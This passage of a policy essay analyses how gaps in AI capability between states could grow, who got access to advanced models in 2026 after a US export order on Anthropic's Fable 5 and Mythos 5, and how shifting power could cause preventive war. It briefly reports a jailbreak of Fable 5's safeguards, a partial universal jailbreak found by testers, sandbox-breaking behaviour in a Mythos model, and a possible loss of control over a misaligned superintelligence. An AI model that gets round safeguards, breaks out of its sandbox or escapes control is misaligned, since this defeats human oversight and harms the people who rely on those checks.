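| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times |

Capability has no natural unit, so one way to make these figures concrete is to measure the effort that goes into training a model. At the rates of recent years, better algorithms and rising spending on training together increase effective training effort roughly seven- to tenfold a year. It therefore doubles about every four months, and a seven-month lag amounts to a three- to fourfold difference. This difference does not make the leader's model three times as useful, and it is a poor measure of military strength.

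A shorter lag can also mean a larger gap in capability if the frontier is advancing faster. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones, but the gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, appeared. At that rate, four months of progress would amount to less than five points, so the frontier seems to have moved faster than its longer-term trend.

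An intelligence explosion would raise the speed much further. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI may improve chips and chip factories as well as software, and that its success attracts more investment. They say that AI companies' heavy use of AI agents for programming is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

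Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability has been doubling once a year, so the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up research, and its capability starts to double every three months. If the follower reaches the same point six months later and speeds up in the same way, the ratio grows to 4 and stays there. If the follower never speeds up, perhaps because it lacks the chips, the ratio is about 11 one year after the leader speeds up and about 90 after two years.

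There is some evidence for the first case. According to The Decoder, American and Chinese developers both say their models are already speeding up their research. The claim by Amadori and co-authors that the leader's advantage can only grow is closer to the second case. It depends on the follower being unable to repeat what the leader did. The most plausible obstacle is a shortage of chips, because AI researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas.

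### How a lead could grow through the economy

Suppose a state produces 25% of world output, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Thirty percent is about twice China's growth rate in its best years. After ten years, the state's output is 13.8 times as large, and the rest of the world's is 1.34 times as large. If world output was 1 at the start, the state now produces 0.25 × 13.8 = 3.45 and the rest produce 0.75 × 1.34 = 1.01. The state's share is then about 77%, and it passes half of world output before the end of the fifth year.

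This result holds only if everyone else keeps growing slowly for the whole decade. If the rest of the world also starts growing by 30% a year two years after the leader, the leader ends the decade with only 35%. If it starts seven months after, which is the average Chinese lag in models, the leader ends with 28%. A short lead in models is therefore far from enough for economic dominance. Something would also have to stop other countries from using AI on a similar scale for years.

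The growth rate is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperforms humans at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the economy.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future in which AI assists workers with one in which it acts autonomously. It estimates that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would cost, on average, between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. By comparison, ten years of growth at 30% instead of 3% would add more than forty times current annual GDP in total. The economic effect Sytsma estimates is therefore much smaller than the one that would give a single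 state most of world output.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

According to the argument that a lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, one state would be the first to automate AI research. Its AI would then improve so quickly that a few months' lead would become an enormous gap, and rivals could not copy the work in time. The state would turn its AI into military and economic power before they caught up. That power would be enough to overcome even a rival with nuclear weapons, and the state would keep control of its own AI throughout.

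The United States looks more likely than China to be first, given China's lag in 2026, but the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, which shows how much a lead can change. Rendall and colleagues stress that an American victory is not guaranteed. It is also uncertain whether automation would produce a sudden jump. Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad among the strongest critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Sullivan and Feldman take seriously the possibility that progress hits limits for a while. Epoch AI's index has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, which is not strong evidence for either side because it shows neither a plateau nor an explosion.

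A rival could shorten a lead by stealing a model's weights, distilling the model, or finding ways to train a similar one on older hardware. Rendall and colleagues note the view that spying could make any advantage short-lived. Open-weight models make copying even easier. In RAND's scenario of widespread AGI, theft and open publication both help many smaller actors catch up with the leaders.

The value of a stolen model depends on how fast the leader's models are improving. If capability doubles once a year, a copy that is three months out of date has 84% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the copy has only an eighth. Spying is therefore least useful against a leader that is improving fast, which is the case the argument for a decisive advantage assumes. Even then, regular thefts would keep a rival much closer than its own research could. The rival also needs enough chips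 to run what it steals, and a state with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

Turning better AI into usable power takes longer than moving from one model to the next. A new missile design still needs a factory, materials, tests and trained crews. AI might speed up all of this, especially with better robots, but probably by less than it speeds up work done entirely on computers. The delay gives rivals time to respond. Cyberattacks are an important exception, because a state can use a better model for them almost immediately.

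Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives practical reasons for doubting that AGI would make a first strike reliable. The attack would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect key systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would soon end mutual nuclear deterrence.

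Destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal would require near-certain success against each weapon. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, and on average two weapons survive. The failures might well be linked, so that either the attacker finds every weapon or a whole group escapes, but the attacker would have to trust an untested system to know which.

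The main reply to Fearon is that people cannot predict what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. They are right, but this is a reason to be uncertain about a decisive advantage, not confident in one. Fearon at least names specific obstacles, and greater intelligence does not obviously remove all of them.

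Fearon's argument mainly concerns invasion and nuclear attack. A leading state that produced most of the world's output could still put great economic pressure on a nuclear power and threaten states without nuclear protection. This advantage would be enormous, but not decisive in the strict sense as long as one rival could refuse the leading state's demands and survive.

Finally, the leading state must control its own AI. If it built a superintelligence whose goals differed from its own, it might lose power along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues, like Brundage, worry that racing undermines safety, which would make such a loss of control more likely.

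The argument depends on six premises, including that rivals cannot copy the work, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 12% chance. At 90% each, the figure is 53%. A decisive advantage is therefore a risk worth planning for, but the evidence does not support expecting one from a lead of several months.

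Governments may act on the belief that the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage, even if that belief is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants who held this belief wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that a state can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a rival to attack, even if no such strike were technically possible.

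## How unequal access is in 2026 and who decides it

Few governments can build a frontier model, so for most of them the gap between the United States and China matters less than what they can get from either country. Their access depends on how much computing power they can use and which models suppliers make available to them. How much their people, firms and government offices use AI is a third measure, and a country can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

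### Computing power, models and use

Computing power is the most concentrated of the three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered records of about 500 large AI clusters. In March 2025, clusters in the United States had about 75% of their combined performance, clusters in China about 15%, and those in all other countries about 10%. Epoch AI estimated that its records covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners in particular have reasons not to disclose their clusters. A cluster's location also doesn't reliably show who controls it, since a company can own a cluster in one country and rent it to customers in another.

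In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute examined what the largest cloud companies offer for rent and found AI chips in just over thirty countries. That count leaves out private and military clusters. A government without local chips can still rent them abroad, but this helps little if its own laws forbid sending the relevant files out of the country. The count is also more than a year old, and companies have built a great deal since.

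Access to the best models is harder to count, because AI companies publish the countries they serve but rarely their customers. The distribution of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, gives a rough idea. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to around 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* repeats the *Financial Times*' list of the 15 countries: America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, eight countries in continental Europe, Japan, South Korea and India.

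With the United States, that makes 16 countries, or 8% of the members of the United Nations. They have a little under 30% of the world's people, and more than half of those live in India. None of the 16 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Even this count overstates access, because it includes any country with a telecom or chip company that has access, whether or not the country's government can use the model.

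Use of AI is less concentrated. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 64%, followed by Singapore at 61%. The rate was 44% in France and only 28% in the United States, home of most of the leading models. Microsoft based these figures on records from its own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population, so they are least reliable where people use other companies' products. Someone who asks one question a month also counts the same as someone who works with AI all day.

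Anthropic's figures for Claude, published in September 2025, show a different pattern. Americans used Claude about 3.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Indians used it about a quarter as much as theirs would. Across countries, use per person was about 0.7% higher for each 1% of extra income. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which probably raises the American figure, and Anthropic does not serve China. Neither company's figures therefore reveal much about use in China, the most important country to compare with America.

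Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. The survey does not distinguish firms that write advertisements with a chatbot from firms that have rebuilt their production around AI. For governments, the best comparison is probably still Public First's survey of public servants. France came last in that survey even though its public ranks near the top in Microsoft's figures, so popular distaste for AI does not explain the result.

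### Why access does not become adoption by itself

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and others do not. In this theory, adoption depends on money and organisational change. The financial side covers how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational side is how far an institution must alter its recruitment, training and habits. Horowitz expects such change to be harder for institutions that are old, define their main task narrowly and spend little on experiments.

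Aircraft carriers demanded a lot of money and organisational change, so very few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing but required a different kind of organisation, and young militant groups adopted it more readily than established ones such as the Provisional IRA. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, Horowitz expects it to hurt the powers that did best under the old system.

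Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but using one is cheap. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. If each of a ministry's 10,000 employees had the model read a million tokens and write 100,000 every month, the ministry would pay $15 per employee, or $150,000 a month in total. If such a ministry does not use AI, the price of the model is probably not the reason.

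The European figures partly support Horowitz. Danish and Romanian firms can buy the same models, yet the Danish rate of use is eight times as high. Denmark is much richer, so money may explain some of this, but Poland is also richer than Bulgaria, and 8 to 9% of firms in both countries used AI. But 55% of large European firms used AI, compared with only 17% of small ones. Large firms tend to be older and more resistant to change, so this gap counts against the theory's emphasis on organisational age. Being able to afford specialists seems to matter more.

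*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, also gives specialists a central role. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve for decades and come to be used in almost every industry. Ding argues that they change the balance of power by spreading slowly across the whole economy, and that inventing them first matters much less. He says a broad supply of ordinary engineers speeds up this spread, as do schools and professional bodies that pass good practice from one industry to another.

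In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in chemistry and much of science. But the United States trained far more mechanical engineers of average ability, spread machine-based production more widely, and overtook the other powers economically. Ding similarly argues that Japan, despite its strength in electronics, did not overtake the United States in the 1980s because it had too few people who could put computers to work in other industries.

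According to Ding, a country could lead in models and still gain less from them than a rival with more people able to apply them. America's 28% is not clear evidence of this, because a high share of chatbot users is not the kind of spread Ding means. The Emirates could have 64% of adults asking a chatbot for recipes and still have very few engineers rebuilding ports and hospitals around AI. The theory also covers decades, so data from the first few years cannot confirm or refute it. Eurostat's survey does offer some support, since a lack of expertise is the most common reason among firms that considered AI and decided against it.

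AI agents might weaken both theories by supplying the missing skills themselves, and Glasswing is an early test of this. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the consulting company Booz Allen reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days. Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months. Between April and July, some Glasswing participants together reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws.

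But people who know a system still have to confirm each flaw, decide which to fix first and approve the repair. Anthropic expects this work to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it. If each flaw took one working day, 129,000 flaws would occupy nearly 600 people for a year. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many they repaired. In an earlier, smaller count in InfoQ (2026), 6,202 of 23,019 flaws (27%) were of high or critical severity. So the model removes the shortage of people who can find flaws, but it creates a shortage of people who can review them in the institutions that Horowitz and Ding would expect to struggle.

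### The order of 12 June

These problems affect only governments that have access to advanced AI. For eighteen days in June 2026, access to two of the most capable models depended on one American official.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. When separate filters detected a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, went only to members of Project Glasswing.

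On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that forbade it to give either version to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. News Times (2026), reprinting Bloomberg, reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting down both versions for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. But the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

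Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three competing explanations:

- Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.
- Anthropic had shared Mythos with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.
- The government was escalating its older quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

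The government pointed to the jailbreak of Fable 5, but that does not explain the order's scope. Amazon, a Glasswing member, had reported the jailbreak, and the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and get the control lifted. Yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners received with Fable 5's safeguards already off. It also barred only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well.

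The South Korean explanation fits those two features better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that some partners were too close to China. A later Commerce letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for the risk that goods end up with someone other than the approved buyer. Both worries most likely played a part. The older quarrel may have made officials quicker to act, though none of the published letters can show that.

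Anthropic replied the same evening that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read and fix some code. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. The company argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence.

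Later tests supported the narrower part of this reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a stake in the result, although it says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government's worry still had some basis, because Anthropic had disclosed at the launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress in a short test towards a jailbreak that would work on a wide range of requests.

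### Whether an answer to a question is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The Commerce Department has long used these letters for other goods, and Just Security notes that the department has often sent them to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before applied them to AI models or to mere access to a model.

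Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis weak. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter barred nearly all foreigners. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

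The government's best reply is that foreigners can use distillation to copy a model from its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the same rules exclude compiled software from the definition, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Legion Legaltech, a software company, sued on 23 June.

If the critics are right, Washington has a stronger claim to control over a model's weights than over its use, because handing over weights plainly releases the technology. This distinction made no practical difference to most foreign governments in June, because they had no weights, Anthropic obeyed within hours, and a lawsuit takes months.

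### Allies, OpenAI and the staged return

The order most affected governments that had just gained access. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada had received access to Mythos earlier the same month. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the decision "a massive wake-up call", though Cohere sells an alternative and stood to gain from alarm. Axios reports that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber defences. European officials complained to Semafor that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

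In the United States, the objections were about precedent. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, said that the action concerned one model but raised questions for the whole industry.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator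 to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that general release was set for the next day.

The arrangement was formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to set up a framework in which companies could offer the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best models were still offline, and it could see what might happen if it refused.

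Also on 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex to the letter. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it, but foreign organisations could not. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, another letter stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

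### What stayed closed after 30 June

Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide the next day, but that Mythos 5 was back for "a set of US organizations" approved on 26 June. The company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other members of Glasswing, in the US and abroad. MeriTalk and others, however, reported that the decision restored global access to both models. The confusion may come from a line Anthropic added on 1 July, which says that access to both models "is now restored" without saying for whom.

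| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, American partners | Mythos 5, foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Glasswing members | Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | More than 100 named institutions | Nobody |
| From 1 July | Public | Named institutions, then others | No licence needed, but no general return |

The legal ban on foreigners' use of Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, but most of the practical restriction remained. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes foreign institutions' access as "in limbo" over the summer. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA did not get it. Britain's testing institute did not get it either, according to a person familiar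 with the matter, although it had been one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos.

Before 12 June, Anthropic chose its foreign partners in consultation with the government. After the order's withdrawal it needed no licence, but it had made promises to the government that it did not want to appear to break. These include early access to important new models for government testers, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms remain secret and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic fails to keep them. The government can therefore still exclude foreigners, and foreign governments cannot read the conditions on which their access depends.

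### The rules at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the public can use Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5. Its unrestricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, is open to organisations that pass a check on their identity and intended use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without passing the check, inside a product that scans their own code. The British institute tested the underlying model before release this time.

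Project Glasswing has become part of that wider checking system. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access, with existing members moving to Specialized Access. Business customers can apply for any level, while subscribers to ordinary paid plans can apply for Defense Access. An application form replaces the hand-picked list, which should help countries that were overlooked.

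American public bodies still have an advantage. On 1 December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted US government security teams on a separate Amazon cloud for government work, unwire.hk reports. That cloud is the first place where approved customers can use the model on data covered by US arms-export rules.

The United States has no general licence rule for the use of AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a control category for model weights and capped chip exports by country. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, saying it "stifled American innovation". For models, voluntary early access and letters to individual companies have taken its place. Each country could have seen from a published rule how it would be treated, but a letter comes without warning and so can do more harm to a country that has planned around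 access.

Unlike the American order, China's proposed export controls would restrict access to model weights but not the use of models on Chinese companies' servers. A government that used American models over the internet and kept Chinese weights as a backup would have had some protection against the American order, but the Chinese rules would stop it from updating that backup with the strongest models.

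### Whether open-weight models make up for denied access

According to Froman, countries outside the United States must choose between models they could lose at any time and open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. How much this gap matters depends on the task. For summarising files, drafting letters or checking tax returns, a model half a year old is a good substitute for the newest one. Even Fable 5's users received answers from an older model in some sessions.

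The June episode is evidence for substitution. Kimi K2.7 found the flaws that had led Washington to act, so foreigners kept the ability to find them and lost only whatever Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do beyond that.

That remainder matters more in computer security, because the defender competes with an attacker. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that researchers had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mythos therefore found at least 150 flaws that Opus missed, and an attacker may need only one. An unnamed security company told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the bugs that Mythos found. These figures come from the company that sells the models, and published flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones. Still, Opus 5.5 is ahead of the open models, so a ministry that depends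 on open models probably faces a larger gap.

The gap is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing members were meant to use that time to repair their systems. An excluded country gets an equally good model at about the same time as criminals do, and starts its repairs then. If repairs to a national bank's systems take four months, a bank with early access can finish them before such models spread, while a bank without it is exposed for those four months.

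Open weights are least useful to the countries with the least computing power. France, Japan or India can run a large open model on chips within its borders. A country with no AI data centre usually has to run a foreign company's open model on chips rented from a foreign company, and the supplier can stop the rental much as Anthropic stopped Fable 5. Such a country could keep a smaller model on a few machines of its own, which would protect its routine work from a sudden order to cut off access but leave it well behind in computer security.

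## Why a growing gap between states can cause a war

Two governments that agree on every fact can still go to war if one is about to become much stronger than the other. AI could cause such a shift within months if one state's models began to improve much faster than its rival's. The rival might then start a *preventive war*, a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Good advice would not necessarily prevent this, since the attacker would learn from it how much weaker it was going to be.

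### The promise a rising state cannot make

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes two states that share something valuable, such as a territory that yields income every year. Either can go to war to lock in its expected share permanently, but fighting destroys part of the value. If one state is weak now but rising, it has to buy off its stronger rival to avoid war. It can hand over all of this year's income and promise generous shares in later years, but the rival knows that it will want better terms once it is strong. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rival does better by fighting today than by accepting the most the rising state can give now and be trusted to give later.

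Powell thinks many theories of war rely too heavily on secrets and misjudgement. In the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany while unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more certain that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy him, and war came as the uncertainty shrank. An AI advisor that had correctly identified Hitler's intentions in 1936 might have led to an earlier war. Long civil wars also fit poorly with explanations based on secrets. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually knows the other's strength quite well.

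### A dispute over five periods

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 in each of five periods, 500 in total. If they fight a war in the first period, the winner gets all of it and each side loses 20 from the fighting. Each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20 = 230 to each. If the odds stay even, an equal split gives each side 250 and neither has a reason to fight.

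Now suppose both states know that A's AI will cut B's chance of winning to 10% from the second period on. A war at that point would be over the remaining 400 and would be worth 0.1 × 400 − 20 = 20 to B. If A sets the terms from then on, it has no reason to give B more than 20. In the first period, A can give B at most the whole 100. B can therefore get at most 120 by waiting but expects 230 from fighting immediately, so it fights.

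A would gladly promise B 240 over the five periods and keep 260, which would be better for both states than war. But B would have to trust A to honor this promise after the first period, when B could no longer do much if A broke it.

The figure of 20 assumes that A has the stronger position in the later bargaining. If B had a stronger position it might get more, but never more than 60, because A could secure 0.9 × 400 − 20 = 340 by fighting. B would then get at most 160 by waiting, and would still attack. Powell's rule is that peace fails when the rise in what the stronger state can secure by force is larger than what peace saves. In the example, the amount A can secure by force rises by 110, from 230 to 340, while peace saves only the two sides' war costs, which total 40.

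How far can B's odds fall before it attacks? Let *q* be B's chance of winning from the second period on. By waiting, B gets at most 100 + (400*q* − 20). This is less than 230 when *q* is below 0.375, so B fights if it expects its odds to fall below 37.5%. A drop of only 12.5 percentage points is enough. (If B can get the better terms just described, the threshold is 27.5%.)

B may also be unsure whether A's AI will work. Suppose B thinks its odds of winning will fall to 10% with probability *r* and otherwise stay even. With even odds, a war in the second period would be worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180 to B. Waiting is then worth at most 100 + 20*r* + 180(1 − *r*), or 280 − 160*r*. This is less than 230 when *r* is above 50/160, or about 31%. B may therefore attack even though it thinks A's AI will probably change nothing. The better bargaining terms would raise this threshold to about 56%.

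These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what a government believes about AI. The argument for a decisive advantage has a 12% chance of holding if each premise has a 70% chance, and a 53% chance if each premise has a 90% chance. B's threshold of 31% lies between these results, so two advisors who differ only modestly on each premise could give opposite recommendations about going to war.

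### Why small steps are safer

If B's odds fall to the same 10%, but by ten points per period, the war does not happen. The last column shows the least A has to give B each period to keep it from fighting.

| Period | B's chance of winning | Value of war to B | A must give B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 230 | 90 |
| 2 | 40% | 140 | 70 |
| 3 | 30% | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 10% | −10 | 0 |

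In the first period, for example, war is worth 230 to B, but it would be worth only 140 in the next period, so A has to give B 90 to make up the difference. A can do this because 100 is available, and it also has enough to make up the difference in each later period. B gets nothing in the last period, but its total over the whole dispute is 230, as much as it expected from a war. If B's odds had fallen to 30% in the second period, a later war would have been worth 100. Even if A had given B all 100 available in the first period, B could have got at most 200 by waiting, so it would have attacked at once.

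An agreement that only slowed AI development could therefore prevent a war, even if state A ended up just as dominant. A shift in power counts as a single step if it happens faster than states can negotiate and deliver concessions. If governments need a year to conclude a treaty, a jump in capability over two months is a single step.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. One is an advantage to striking first. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and whichever state attacks first has more than a 62.5% chance of winning, each expects more than half the original prize from attacking first (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). No split can then satisfy both. AI that made surprise cyberattacks much more effective could have this result even if both states had it. The other situation is a concession that strengthens whoever receives it, as the Golan Heights would strengthen an army that held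 them. Selling advanced chips to a rival is similar. Small concessions of this kind need not lead to war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, it becomes certain in Powell's model only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

### Where the example is too simple

In the example, a war settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on a rival's AI probably would not. A could rebuild its data centres, and its researchers would still know how to train the models. If B expected to face the same problem again two years later, it would gain much less from attacking.

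The example also assumes that war does limited damage. B attacks as long as the damage it would suffer is worth less than 150, which is 30% of everything in dispute. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. For two nuclear powers, the danger therefore arises mainly when B thinks it can attack without nuclear retaliation, or thinks A's AI will soon make B's nuclear weapons useless and threaten its survival.

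The example also assumes that the territory's yield stays constant. Suppose instead that A's AI raised the yield from the second period on, and that a war would prevent this increase. Once the yield reached 375 per period, B would prefer to wait, because even a 10% chance of winning four periods of it would be worth 130. Growth on that scale could preserve peace even if A's intentions did not change. But if the new wealth came mostly from A's own data centres, which B could not hope to capture, it would give B less reason to wait.

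The most important simplification is that A cannot limit its own rise. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in a model where both sides know all the facts, power shifts never cause war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have given up weapons programmes and created demilitarised zones for this reason. A could promise to slow its AI development or share its AI, so that B's odds never fell far in one step. Unlike a promise of future payments, this would take effect before A became strong. B would still need to be able to check that A was keeping its promise, which is harder for AI than for a demilitarised zone.

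Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may find it cheaper to try to eliminate a threat than to deter it forever. An open-ended AI race could create this problem, since each side would have to keep spending to avoid falling behind.

### What the record of nuclear weapons suggests

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison because they spread unevenly and made some states much more dangerous than others. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states and found that military disputes and war were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, but that the odds of war dropped steeply when both did. If this carried over to AI, equal access would make the world much safer, and a gap would be more dangerous than having no advanced AI at all.

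Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely. In an article about the replication, Bell and Miller (2013) trace that estimate to a computational error. They also point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most of them are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive.

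Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons have more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states that acquire the bomb widen their interests and get into disputes with countries they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputes the finding of more low-level conflict, arguing that it depends on treating very different pairs of states as comparable. With other methods, the emboldening effect is much less reliable, while nuclear-armed states are consistently less likely to be the target of military disputes.

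So the statistics give little support to the claim that a gap in weapons by itself causes major wars. They also apply only loosely to AI. A state either has a working bomb or does not, and a test usually reveals it, whereas an AI lead is a matter of degree that outsiders can misjudge and that can shrink suddenly if a rival steals a copy of the model. The finding about wider interests may be the most relevant if it is true, because AI-enabled cyberattacks would let a state act against distant countries it had previously ignored.

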